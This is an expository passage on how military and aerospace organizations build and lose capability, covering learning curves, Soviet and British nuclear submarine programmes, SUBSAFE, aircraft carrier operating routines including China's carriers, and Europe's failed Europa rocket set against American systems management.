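Forgetting also helps followers, because it reduces the advantage of having started early. With δ at 0.96, a factory that has built at a steady rate for decades never has more experience than 25 months' output. A newcomer building at the same rate would have about 62 percent of the leader's experience after two years and 91 percent after five. At that point it would need only about 6 percent more hours per aircraft than the leader. So production experience of this kind cannot explain a lead of thirty years unless the follower builds far fewer units or the leader keeps moving on to harder products. Other kinds of knowledge may last longer, since when Benkard wrote, researchers had documented organizational forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which need a lot of labour and have high staff turnover.

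### Recognizing capability before the result

Explaining a lead by the leader's "capability" may be circular. An analyst might credit a navy's quiet submarines to its integration capability, then cite the same submarines as evidence of that capability. Causal ambiguity makes this problem worse, because a theorist can always say that the decisive practices are the ones nobody can identify. Routines are also hard to observe. More than twenty years after Nelson and Winter's book, Becker and colleagues admitted that researchers had made slow progress in understanding how routines emerge, change and affect organizations.

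A long run of successes is weak evidence of a firm's ability if the firm was picked out because of that run. If 100 equally able firms each attempt five projects, with a 50 percent chance of success on each, on average about three firms will succeed all five times by luck. Journalists may then credit their success to their culture. How those firms do on their next five projects would be a better test of whether they were skilled or lucky.

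A researcher can avoid circular reasoning by identifying the capable organizations before the outcome is known. Signs of capability include repeated success on earlier projects, the share of parts that fail inspection, the number of faults that remain at the final test, and how closely a programme keeps to its announced schedule. Each can mislead by itself, since a yard can lower its defect rate by inspecting less carefully or meet its schedule by promising very little. If the theory is right, an organization that does well on all of them, on work as difficult as its rivals', should be more likely to succeed on its next project.

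Prencipe's gearbox study measured specialization by dividing a firm's share of the industry's gearbox patents by its share of all the industry's patents. A value below 1 meant that the firm specialized in gearboxes less than its competitors did. Companies A and C were both below 1 in the decade before their failures, and B's figure was rising. But Prencipe interpreted these numbers after the failures, and an analyst in 1996 could reasonably have taken a low value as a sign of sensible outsourcing.

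Lockheed's records are better evidence that a company can become more capable without winning in the market. The company became much more skilled at building the TriStar, cutting the work in each aircraft by about five-sixths in five years, but still lost several billion dollars on it. The TriStar competed fiercely with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and rarely sold for more than the cost of building one more.

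## Nuclear submarines: reactor safety, quietness and a trained supply base

Submarine noise is a better measure of an organization's skill than airliner sales, because noise does not depend on what customers will pay. The American and Soviet navies listened to each other's submarines for decades, and public testimony shows roughly when each side learned to build boats the other could barely hear.

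### When the lag should start

The US Navy commissioned *Nautilus* in 1954. Britain's first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*, followed in 1963. According to a 2011 RAND study for the British Ministry of Defence, the United States supplied its reactor plant, a type already proven in the American Skipjack class. The next British boats, the Valiant class, were the first of wholly British design. The Soviet Union had three classes of nuclear submarine at sea in the early 1960s, though it had no ally that could supply a reactor. A determined state could evidently build a working nuclear submarine within ten years of *Nautilus*, with or without help.

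In exercises in 1955 *Nautilus* ran at 24 knots, made simulated attacks on 16 ships and could outrun the homing torpedoes of the day. But none of these early boats was quiet. A diesel-electric submarine can shut down its engine and run slowly on its battery, but *Nautilus* needed pumps to push coolant through the reactor whenever it supplied power. The gears between the turbine and the propeller shaft added more noise. In December 1956 a study called Project Nobska warned that nuclear power might not be the best choice for a submarine until engineers could make it quieter. The US Navy did not launch its first quiet nuclear submarine, USS *Thresher*, until 1960.

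Measuring the lag in quietness from *Nautilus* therefore overstates it, because for the first few years there was no quiet nuclear submarine to copy. The dates in Cote's history allow a fairer comparison.

| Standard | First American boat | First comparable Soviet boat | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear propulsion | *Nautilus*, 1954 | November, Hotel and Echo classes, early 1960s | 7 years |
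| Machinery insulated from the hull | *Thresher*, 1960 | Victor III class, 1978 | 18 years |
| Overall noise of a Sturgeon-class boat | *Sturgeon*, 1967 | Akula class, mid-1980s | 18 years |

The figures for quieting are rough. Cote infers what was inside the Victor III from American testimony about how it sounded. The Akula also came close to early boats of the Los Angeles class, which followed the Sturgeons, so the lag measured against those boats would be shorter. Still, eighteen years is a better estimate of the Soviet lag in quieting than the thirty years between *Nautilus* and the Akula.

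### Why one bad pump can spoil a quiet boat

Navies find distant submarines mainly with passive sonar, which detects sound without emitting any. It picks up noise across a broad range of frequencies from the propeller and from water flowing over the hull. It also picks up steady tones, each from a particular rotating part, such as a pump, a generator or a gear.

The noise from these sources adds up. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, and the greatest range R at which a listener can detect the boat is

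R = c · √(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

Here N₁ to Nₙ are the noise outputs of the boat's machines, and c depends on the listener's sonar and the background noise of the sea. Suppose a listener can detect a submarine with ten equally loud pumps from 100 kilometres away. Engineers who cut the noise of every pump by 99 percent reduce that range to 10 kilometres. If they miss one pump, the range is 33 kilometres, and the listener can cover about eleven times as much sea as with a 10-kilometre range. Further work on the nine quiet pumps would achieve almost nothing until somebody fixed the tenth, whereas in Kremer's formula a given proportional improvement helps equally in any task.

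Layers in the ocean bend and trap sound, so real ranges do not follow this rule exactly. The US Navy's methods made a single noisy pump an even bigger problem. Its seabed listening network, SOSUS, used 1,000-foot lines of underwater microphones and filtered the sound into narrow frequency bands. A listener tuned to the tenth pump's tone would hear it from about as far away as before, even if engineers had quieted the other nine. In favourable conditions, SOSUS could detect such tones across an entire ocean basin.

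Quietening one part of a submarine usually means redesigning others. On *Thresher*, designers placed the engineering plant on a raft, a flexible mount that kept most of the plant's vibration from reaching the hull. The raft took up space, so the hull had to be larger, and with the same reactor as a Skipjack the boat was a few knots slower. The pipes that brought in seawater had to flex with the raft and still withstand the pressure outside. The reactor's heavy shielding also had to fit into the hull. An alternative design, USS *Tullibee*, used electric drive to avoid noisy gears, but its small reactor could barely push it to 20 knots. The Navy later built USS *Narwhal* to test a reactor in which the coolant circulates naturally, with less need for pumps.

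A submarine's own noise drowns out the faint sounds its sonar needs to pick up, so a quieter boat is better at finding others as well as harder to find. This makes these compromises more worthwhile.

### Listening to one's own submarines

In 1965 Robert Morse, the assistant secretary of the navy for research and development, testified that there were "no secrets or no real magic" in quieting American submarines. Engineers had looked at every machine, its mounting and its connections to the sea, and had improved them in many small steps. Morse expected the Soviet Union to take the same steps eventually.

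The Americans could take those steps because they could measure the results. The Navy built SOSUS to find Soviet submarines but also used it to listen to its own submarines. Designers at the David Taylor Model Basin tried to build boats that the network could not detect, while Bell Labs and several oceanographic laboratories worked on detecting them. *Thresher*'s early trials revealed unexpected tones from its propeller. SOSUS also picked up submarines in service that had become louder as machinery wore out. A rival with a complete set of American drawings would have had none of these measurements, and no obvious way to get them without its own listening network.

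Even so, Cote did not think the American lead was secure. It rested on persistent attention to detail rather than a fundamental breakthrough, and he argued that the Soviet Union would have caught up quickly if the United States had relaxed.

### *Thresher* and the certification of submarines

*Thresher* was the most advanced submarine in the American fleet when it sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. The crew's last resort was to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed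 air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

About 3,000 of *Thresher*'s silver-brazed joints had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the boat. They found 14 percent substandard, which suggests more than 400 in the whole submarine. A substandard joint does not necessarily fail, but a submarine with so many joints needs a very low defect rate. To have a 99 percent chance that all 3,000 are sound, a shipyard can have no more than about one bad joint in 300,000.

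Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the boat can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with reactor safety, fire and weapons. SUBSAFE covers design, materials, fabrication and testing. Workers sign a record of each job, independent reviewers check it, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine. The Navy will not certify even good work without this evidence. According to NAVSEA, the naval command that runs the programme, the records can go back as far as the quarry a metal came from. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the repair and its testing in the same way.

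The programme also prevents managers from excusing a late submarine from a requirement on their own. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but a separate technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and another independent office carries out audits.

From 1915 to 1963, the US Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years on average. According to NAVSEA, it has lost only one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen between 1963 and Sullivan's testimony in 2003, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But better boats probably explain some of it, since nuclear submarines had been at sea for only the last eight years of the earlier period.

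SUBSAFE's requirements are written in a manual, and an admiral explained in a public hearing how the system works, which complicates the idea that an organization's most valuable knowledge is tacit. But the manual did not guarantee that people would follow it. In the mid-1980s, after several breakdowns in certified components, a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy now has submarine staff watch a film about *Thresher* every year and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. A rival could copy the forms quickly, but it would also need suppliers who fill them in honestly and inspectors who can stop a submarine from sailing.

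### What the Soviet Union learned and bought

Soviet submarines stayed loud for much longer than the US Navy expected. The second generation, which began deploying in 1968, was still easy to track, and by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. Navy engineers confidently predicted that the Delta-class missile submarines going to sea in 1976 would be much quieter. They were wrong, and one of them later admitted that they had lost a lot of credibility.

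A shortage of engineering talent does not explain this well. In the same years Soviet designers produced the Alfa class, which was so fast and deep-diving that the US Navy started a programme to improve its own torpedoes. The Alfa's reactor was cooled by molten lead and bismuth, and in port it needed a constant supply of steam from the shore to keep the metal from solidifying. The Soviet navy deployed only six. For years Soviet designers put speed and depth ahead of silence. The Soviet Union also favoured land-based nuclear missiles, so its missile submarines had lower priority for funding.

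Cote writes that information from John Walker's spy ring showed Moscow how vulnerable its missile submarines were to American attack submarines. In the mid and late 1970s, Soviet naval exercises shifted from cutting Western sea lanes to protecting missile submarines close to home. American analysts could not explain the change until the Navy broke the ring in 1985. Soviet commanders could change patrol areas fairly quickly, but making the submarines quieter took years of shipyard work. Cote does not credit Walker with starting the quieting programme, so the affair is better evidence that espionage changed Soviet tactics than that it led directly to quieter submarines.

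The Victor III, which appeared in 1978, was the first Soviet submarine to surprise the US Navy with its quietness. Admiral James Watkins testified in 1984 that American forces could still find it with towed arrays, long lines of microphones pulled behind a ship or submarine. The arrays picked up the low tones from its propeller blades. Cote concludes from this that Soviet builders had already dealt with much of the machinery noise, probably with rafts and other methods that the Americans had introduced on *Thresher*.

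The propeller was the remaining source of noise. The Toshiba machine tools let Soviet builders cut propellers with swept-back blades, which produce weaker tones. The Akula combined such propellers with the quiet machinery of the Victor III. The Akula's tones no longer stood out from its general noise, and it could evade SOSUS. One participant recalled that the entire U.S. Navy had to deploy to find and follow a single submarine.

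The order of events suggests that Soviet engineering played a larger role in the Akula's quietness than the story often told, of stolen secrets and illegal exports, implies. The machine tools helped so much because Soviet builders had already quietened the rest of the boat. Ten years earlier, the same propellers on a submarine with loud pumps and gears would have made little difference to how far away SOSUS could detect it. An export ban on one tool can therefore matter far more once a rival has solved every other problem.

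It is hard to say how much of the eighteen-year lag came from lack of skill. Once the Soviet Union had its first fairly quiet boat, it needed well under ten years to produce one to match a Sturgeon. The whole effort took longer, because work on the Victor III must have begun some time before 1978. Even so, the evidence suggests that a late start caused much of the lag, and that a Soviet government determined to build quiet submarines in the 1960s could have shortened it considerably.

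The American lead also had a natural limit. In 1986 Admiral Kinnard McKee, the Navy's director of nuclear propulsion, predicted that American and Soviet capabilities would eventually converge, and that someday nobody would be able to find a submarine by any method. Once a boat is quieter than the sea around it, making it quieter still brings little benefit, so a follower that keeps improving will eventually match the leader for practical purposes.

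### Britain's gap and the *Astute*

Britain is evidence of what happens when a country that can build nuclear submarines stops designing them. In the three decades after *Dreadnought*, it built 26, all but three at the Vickers shipyard in Barrow, where employment passed 13,000. Hundreds of Ministry of Defence engineers worked out the initial designs, and about 50 ministry staff at the yard checked construction. The end of the Cold War then delayed the next class, the Astute. When the ministry signed the contract for it in March 1997, almost twenty years had passed since the design of the previous class, the Vanguard, and employment at Barrow had fallen to about 3,000.

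Submarine designers and builders, like Lockheed's factory, lose skill when they lack work, as the U.S. Naval Institute (2012) warns. RAND adds that better maintenance has made the problem worse, since submarines that last longer are replaced less often and engineers get less practice. Barrow had filled part of the gap with surface ships, but these were far simpler than a nuclear submarine and needed the same remaining designers as the *Astute*. Many approved suppliers had also left the business when orders stopped, and replacing them took time.

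The plan was to save money by reusing parts of existing submarines, and the ministry expected only four of the thirteen major systems to be new. But the reactor came from the much larger Vanguard class, so the hull had to be wider and longer than the Trafalgar-class hull the plan relied on. The new boats also had to be quieter. Ten of the thirteen systems ended up new or heavily modified. The ministry had underestimated how much changing one part of a submarine affects the others, an error it might have avoided if more of its experienced designers had still been there.

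Three-dimensional design software did not make up for the missing experience. The ministry and the contractor had assumed it would reduce the work, but it increased the cost because few British designers knew how to use it on anything as dense as a submarine. The new drawings also specified how to build each section. Barrow's workers were used to sparse drawings and to deciding for themselves how to assemble the parts, so the extra detail confused them at first. Construction started before the design was complete, and the contract paid the yard for the amount of pipe and cable it installed, so workers fitted pipes and cables early and later had to rip some of them out.

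By 2009 the programme was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, above the original contract price, and the first boat was 57 months late. Lost skill was only part of the reason. The ministry had given the contract to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine, at a price below the ministry's own estimate. It had also cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four, believing that industry could manage the risks alone. Inflation also raised the cost. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much a gap in orders would have cost under an experienced contractor with a realistic budget.

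In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, for help with the *Astute*, through an agreement with the US government. About 100 of the company's experienced designers and managers worked on the submarine. Roughly a dozen moved to Barrow, and the others sent detailed drawings from the United States over a secure data link. They adapted the design software, helped to draw up a master plan for the whole programme, and taught the yard to fit out hull sections standing on end, as Electric Boat had done on American submarines. An Electric Boat employee eventually became project director at Barrow. The ministry also renegotiated the contract and took back much of the responsibility it had given away, so Electric Boat's help was not the only reason for the progress that followed.

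A hundred people probably saved Britain years of relearning, though the yard employed thousands. They succeeded partly because Barrow still had a shipyard, a reactor supplier and some experienced staff, and because the American government allowed them to explain what they knew. They could answer questions from the shop floor and notice when the yard was following the drawings incorrectly, which a spy with the same drawings could not have done. The improvement was still incomplete when HMS *Astute* entered service in August 2010. Several people told RAND that Barrow had not yet applied all the corrections from the first boat to later ones.

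## Aircraft carriers: operating routines learned through accidents

Electric Boat helped Barrow mostly by showing people how to work, and operating an aircraft carrier depends even more on this kind of know-how. A carrier delivered in perfect order is of little use until several thousand people have learned to operate jets from it. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) describes a gap after the Second World War between the spread of carrier technology and the spread of carrier warfare as a practice.

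### One launch and one landing

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations aboard American carriers. Work on deck starts with parking, because one aircraft in the wrong place can block all the others. Handlers plan the moves with models on a miniature deck. One of the researchers tried this and jammed the model deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side.

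To launch an aircraft, sailors in blue jackets move it, sailors in purple fuel it, and directors in yellow guide it to the catapult. The catapult's power must match the aircraft's weight, including that day's fuel and weapons, because a jet launched with too little power falls into the sea ahead of the ship. A sailor therefore holds up a board showing the weight, and the pilot confirms it.

A landing jet tries to catch one of four cables, each connected to a braking machine below deck called an arresting-gear engine. Each engine has its own compartment and its own team, which sets it by hand for the weight of the incoming aircraft. The control tower and the landing signal officer, who stands beside the landing area, both repeat the settings. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a mistake. The pilot goes to full power on touching the deck, in case the hook misses every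 cable and the jet has to take off again.

If the crew sets the arresting gear for 15 tonnes and the jet weighs 20, the cable pulls with only three-quarters of the force needed. A jet that should stop in 100 metres would need 133, and may roll off the end of the deck. If the crew sets it for 25 tonnes, the cable pulls 25 percent too hard and may tear out the hook.

On a busy day, crews make between 600 and 1,000 of these settings, four for each landing. Experienced chiefs told Rochlin and colleagues that perhaps six or seven serious errors had occurred in the whole American fleet in twenty years, a rate the researchers estimated at about one per million settings. A typical deployment involves 30,000 to 40,000 settings, so at that rate a carrier would have a serious error about once in 29 deployments. At one error per 10,000 settings, it would have three or four every deployment. But the estimate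 relies on the chiefs' memories, and the Navy kept no record of errors that someone caught in time.

### Reliable work by a changing crew

The researchers followed two carriers, *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. They were puzzled that the ships performed so well with such inexperienced people. Almost the entire crew changed every forty months, and about half the officers left each year. At Lockheed, by contrast, turnover had probably destroyed much of the factory's experience.

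Carriers kept their operating routines because crew members left at different times and newcomers learned from those who remained. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, often spent long careers in one trade and moved among similar ships. Nearly everyone else was teaching a junior while learning a new job. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that turnover even helped, since new officers questioned old habits and carried lessons from ship to ship.

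These routines worked only while the ship kept operating aircraft. After an ordinary refit, a crew spent many weeks practising with individual aircraft, then many more increasing the number on deck. The Navy once shortened a carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish its training during a difficult exercise, at visibly greater risk.

The Navy had manuals for all this, but they mostly warned against actions that had once ended badly and gave little guidance on making the whole ship run smoothly. One project on *Carl Vinson* would have required staff to enter almost everything about the ship's operations into a computer system. This proved nearly impossible because probably no one person in the Navy knew it all. "The ship in operation is the only reliable 'manual'," the researchers wrote. A rival with the manuals would learn valuable lessons about what to avoid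 but would need a working ship to learn the rest.

A carrier's formal hierarchy is steep, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop flying on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. A sailor who turns out to be wrong may be criticized but is not punished. Another navy could quickly copy this rule, but its sailors would follow it only if they trusted their officers not to punish them for being wrong.

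Rochlin and colleagues were responding to the more pessimistic view of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In these systems, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the steps follow each other so closely that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a small local problem combined with the operators' misunderstanding of the reactor's condition and quickly grew into a crisis. A carrier's deck also fits Perrow's description well.

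The two views are compatible, since an accident can be both inevitable and rare. The American fleet had six or seven serious setting errors despite all the checks. The carrier study had no badly run carrier for comparison, so it cannot show which habits made the ships reliable. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations are only part of a carrier's work and may not represent the whole. Shortly before the 1987 article appeared, *Enterprise* ran onto a rock off San Diego, and the researchers thought an overambitious exercise might have been partly to blame.

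### The price of learning to fly jets at sea

The crews that impressed the researchers had inherited lessons from four decades of accidents. *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (Rubel, 2010) reports that the US Navy and Marine Corps lost almost 12,000 aircraft, or nearly six a week, and more than 8,500 aircrew between 1949 and 1988. These totals include helicopters, trainers and patrol planes, so they overstate the losses from carrier jets alone. But some jets had terrible records. Of the 1,261 F-8 Crusaders built, 1,106 were involved in mishaps.

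In 1950, a staff off Korea tried to swap 64 Panther jets between two carriers in bad weather. The planners had not allowed for how quickly jets burn fuel. Heavy seas were pitching the decks, there was no airfield ashore to send the jets to, and many of the jets broke up as they landed. A staff officer remembered the admiral putting his head in his hands and shaking.

In 1954, naval aviation lost 776 aircraft, and its accident rate was well above 50 per 100,000 flight hours. By 2010 the rate was normally one or less. Rubel, a former naval aviator, blames much of the early toll on a culture in which pilots flew by feel and followed few written procedures. A critical report by Captain James Flatley in 1953 helped change that culture. The Navy set up squadrons to train new pilots on the aircraft they would fly in the fleet, trained safety officers, and investigated accidents more carefully. Some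 aviators resisted, fearing that standard procedures would stop pilots from thinking for themselves.

Better aircraft also helped. Rubel argues that the Navy did not substantially overcome its problems with jets until the F/A-18 Hornet arrived in 1983, and its accident rate did not fall to the Air Force's level until 1988. Twenty-two Navy fighters first flew between 1945 and 1959, compared with five in the next 46 years, so early pilots repeatedly had to learn to fly unfamiliar and often badly flawed aircraft. A navy that starts later would still have to train its own crews, but it should not have to lose 12,000 aircraft, because it can begin with a mature jet.

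### Fast-moving ideas and the example of Japan

While American pilots were dying in large numbers, ideas about carriers were moving quickly between navies. Britain developed three of the most important around 1950. The angled deck slants the landing area to one side, so a jet that misses the cables can fly off again without hitting the aircraft parked ahead. The steam catapult launches heavier aircraft than earlier catapults could, and the mirror landing aid uses a light to show pilots whether they are too high or too low. The US Navy had adopted all three by the mid-1950s.

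The Navy could adopt the inventions because it already had the absorptive capacity in its carriers, pilots and shipyards. Its crews still had to relearn how to launch, land and park aircraft on an angled deck. Rochlin and colleagues say that no books explained how to fit the new equipment into existing routines, and that crews learned it all at sea. The inventions, as transferable insights, crossed the Atlantic within a few years, but the Navy's accident rate did not match the Air Force's until about three decades later.

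Japan's record between the world wars shows that learning to operate carriers need not take so long. Kowner, in *Passing the Baton*, writes that Japanese naval officers saw the potential of aeroplanes as early as 1909. In 1914 Japanese aircraft from a converted ship attacked the German base at Qingdao in the first air raid from the sea. Soon after the war Japan commissioned *Hōshō*, the first warship designed and built as a carrier. British instructors helped train Japan's naval aviators in the early 1920s. In December 1941 six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor.

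By then Japan and the United States had both overtaken Britain, which had started ahead. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* attributes this to the British navy's failure to adapt its command structure and doctrine, since all three navies had similar technology. But Japan was learning when aircraft were light and slow and no navy had much of a head start. Flying heavy jets at night from a crowded deck is much harder to learn.

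### Why few states adopted carriers

According to Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory*, how widely a military innovation spreads depends on its *financial intensity* (how much money a state needs to adopt it) and the *organizational capital* it requires (an organization's capacity to change how it recruits, trains and fights). Nuclear weapons are expensive but demand relatively little reorganization, and even a crude bomb is powerful. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, which Horowitz attributes to the organizational change it would have required.

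Carrier warfare requires a great deal of money and organizational capacity for change. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that few states will adopt it and that others will ally with the leader or find another way to oppose it. He finds that most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

Few navies operate carriers, but most states may not have needed them. Land-based aircraft can defend a country's own coast, and allies of the United States can rely on the American fleet. A state's lack of a carrier therefore does not show that it could not operate one. Britain had invented much of the technology and flown jets at sea for decades, but it retired its last catapult carrier in the late 1970s after deciding that it could not afford replacements. Counting carrier navies exaggerates how hard carriers are to operate, so better evidence comes from countries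 that wanted carriers, could pay for them, and had to learn to operate them.

The Soviet Union is only a partial example. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book, says that the Soviet navy had money and experts but never built a carrier comparable to the American ones, partly for organizational reasons. In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues predicted that Soviet crews would need several two- or three-year training cycles to approach Western flying rates, and would probably lose lives in the process. They noted that the Soviet navy was more rigid than the American one and did far less training on the job.

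That forecast was never fairly tested. The *Admiral Kuznetsov* had barely entered service when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the nuclear-powered *Ulyanovsk* was never completed. Carriers also had limited value to a navy that by then was mainly concerned with protecting missile submarines close to home.

### China's three carriers

China is a better test because it has had money, time and a strong desire for carriers. It bought *Kuznetsov*'s unfinished sister ship from Ukraine and put it into service in 2012 as *Liaoning*. It has since built two more and has openly copied American practice. Naval News' *Chinese Navy Releases Footage Of Flight Operations From New Aircraft Carrier “Fujian”* noted that the newest ship's deck crews mostly wear the same jacket colours as American crews for the same jobs, though the sailors who handle fuel wear blue. TWZ's *New Chinese Aircraft Carrier’s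 Catapult Control Bubble Looks Very Familiar* pointed out that the ship's catapult control station closely resembles the American one.

*Liaoning* made its first training voyage to the western Pacific in December 2016, more than four years after entering service, according to the state-run Global Times article *Chinese expert calls Japan’s six reports on PLA activities over two days* (2026). The second carrier, *Shandong*, an improved *Liaoning*, entered service in December 2019 and made the same kind of voyage in April 2023, a little over three years later. The reduction in time is modest, but it suggests that some experience carried over.

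Both ships launch aircraft from a ramp, which limits the fuel and weapons a jet can carry. The third carrier, *Fujian*, has catapults. The Maritime Executive's *China Commissions its Third and Most Advanced Aircraft Carrier* reports that China skipped steam catapults in favor of electromagnetic ones, which only one other ship, USS *Gerald R. Ford*, had. There is no public information on how reliable the Chinese catapults are. TWZ's *China Commissions Newest Aircraft Carrier With Its Electromagnetic Catapults Front And Center* reports that the American ones have had continuing problems. The US Navy has therefore had to learn again, despite its long experience with steam.

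*Fujian* entered service in November 2025. In April 2026, an expert quoted in Global Times' *China’s aircraft carrier Fujian to achieve full combat capability in 2026* (2026) said its aircraft had completed basic training by day and night and in good and bad weather. But on the ship's first anniversary, experts in Global Times' *One year on, Fujian carrier pushes toward full combat readiness* (2026) still listed night and rough-sea flying, and sustained intensive use of the catapults, as goals. Global Times also claimed that *Fujian* had done in one year what took other countries years, which, if true, applies to the early steps.

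China has not published how quickly *Fujian* can launch and recover aircraft. In Lendon and Chang's *China’s newest aircraft carrier not as capable as 50-year-old US ship*, two former American carrier officers estimated that the layout of the ship's deck limits it to about 60 percent of the rate of the older Nimitz class. More practice would not remove that limit, though a better design for the next ship might.

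*Liaoning* is easier to judge because Japan's defence ministry counts its flights. The Japan News' *140 Chinese Aircraft Takeoffs, Landings Conducted From Liaoning, Japan's Defense Ministry Says* (2025) reported about 140 takeoffs and landings over four days in December 2025. The following spring, the ministry counted about 170 in three days, including helicopters, according to Jiji Press' *China Conducts 170 Aircraft Takeoffs, Landings on Flattop in Pacific*. That is about 28 landings a day. American carriers in the 1980s averaged around 40 landings a day over a whole deployment, including days without flying, and 150 to 250 on busy days. *Liaoning* carries fewer aircraft and its J-15 fighters have had faults, so the gap does not reflect skill alone.

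China's carriers also spend much less time far from home. As of early November 2026, *Liaoning*'s longest Pacific deployment was the 40 days it completed in June, according to UA.News' *Chinese supply ships passed near Japan at least 8 times*. The American deployments that Rochlin and colleagues described lasted six to eight months. *Liaoning* was close to breaking its record that November, but *Shandong* had been under repair since January and *Fujian* was still training closer to home. This is partly by choice, since the wars China is most likely to fight are close to its coast.

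## Large rockets: management authority and testing of the whole system

A carrier crew can practise thousands of landings on the same ship, but each rocket in the 1960s flew only once. Engineers therefore had to find most faults on the ground, before all the parts had worked together in flight. In the decade when the United States reached the Moon, a group of European countries tried to build a much smaller rocket, and every flight with more than one working stage failed.

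### How Europe divided a rocket

Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile as a weapon in 1960 and offered it to its neighbours as the first stage of a satellite launcher, partly to avoid wasting its investment and partly to win French support for joining the Common Market. The partners formed the European Launcher Development Organisation, or ELDO, and divided the work on the rocket, called Europa, by country. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy built the test satellite, the Netherlands the equipment for radioing measurements to the ground, and Belgium the ground guidance station. Australia provided the launch site.

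As Johnson (2002) explains in *The Secret of Apollo*, ELDO's central secretariat could neither award contracts nor direct the engineering. Each government hoped to learn its neighbours' technology while protecting its own, so the governments gave the secretariat as little as possible of the data it needed to fit the stages together. Within a year everyone involved could see that ELDO had an "interface problem". ELDO set up an industrial group to deal with the problem, but the group also failed.

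An interface is a boundary between components, such as a bolted joint, a plug, or the order in which two machines have to act. When the German and Italian teams first connected their parts of Europa, the connecting rings had different diameters. Engineers can see that kind of mismatch on the ground, but they are much less likely to see a fault like the one between the British and French stages, whose electrical systems disturbed each other at the moment of separation.

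| Date | Working stages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1966, five flights | First only | Stage worked, though a false tracking reading led controllers to destroy one |
| August 1967 | First and second | Second stage did not ignite |
| December 1967 | First and second | Second stage did not separate |
| November 1968 | All three | Third stage failed after separation |
| July 1969 | All three | Third stage did not ignite |
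| June 1970 | All three | Cover over the satellite did not come off |
| November 1971 | Four, on the enlarged Europa 2 | Guidance failed and the rocket exploded |

By Johnson's count, interface difficulties caused five of the six multi-stage failures. The inquiry into the last flight similarly found that the trouble lay in how the parts were joined, according to Badenoch's *Europe goes up with a bang*. The British firm Marconi had supplied guidance and control units without explaining them, and the German team that installed them neither knew how they worked nor took responsibility for them.

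Europa is a less clear example of good parts badly integrated than its reputation suggests. Blue Streak came from a mature missile programme, but the French and German stages were new, and new stages often fail for ordinary reasons. The online encyclopedia Astronautix attributes every failure to reach orbit to an unreliable third stage. That can't fully explain the June 1970 failure, when the third stage worked but the satellite's cover did not.

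European engineers could build rockets. France had put a satellite into orbit with its own launcher in 1965, and Britain did the same in October 1971, eight days before Europa 2 exploded. Those rockets were smaller than Europa 2, but a single government was in charge of each.

### Systems management as a procedure

American rockets had also failed often. In 1954 the US Air Force put Bernard Schriever in charge of building its first intercontinental missiles. The Air Force was used to aircraft, which a pilot could fly dozens of times while engineers corrected the design, but a test missile could fly only once. Nobody on the ground could step in during a test, because an engine could explode within half a second of its flame becoming unstable.

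Schriever hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to oversee the design of the whole missile. Its first important contribution was a blunter nose cone, which weighed 1.6 tonnes instead of 3.2. A lighter nose cone needs less fuel to lift it, less fuel needs smaller tanks, and so on down the rocket. With these further savings, which a team responsible only for the nose cone would not have counted, the planned launch weight fell from about 209 tonnes to 109, and the number of engines from five to three.

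Schriever also fought for authority. He found that his test facilities needed 38 separate approvals, and in 1955 he and his allies got the government to send all ballistic missile decisions through one committee. By 1958 the lead time for industrial facilities had dropped from 251 days to 43.

All this made the programme fast, but in the late 1950s the missiles still failed more than half the time, and Congress began asking why they cost so much. Engineers and managers responded by adding controls on the work, and the combination became known as *systems management*. Johnson defines it as a set of structures and processes for quickly producing something new and dependable at a predictable cost. He sees it as a bargain in which military officers wanted speed, scientists wanted novelty, engineers wanted dependability, and managers wanted predictable costs.

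Suppose the team building a rocket's second stage wants to replace a valve with a heavier, more reliable one. An *interface control document* records the limits it has agreed with the teams building adjoining parts, such as weights, dimensions, voltages and signal timing. If the new valve stays within those limits, the other stages are unaffected. Otherwise, the team must submit a request stating the technical effects, cost and delay, and someone with authority over the whole rocket decides. If the change is approved, every team works from the same revised drawings. This process, called *configuration control*, ensures that the rocket on the pad is the one the engineers analysed.

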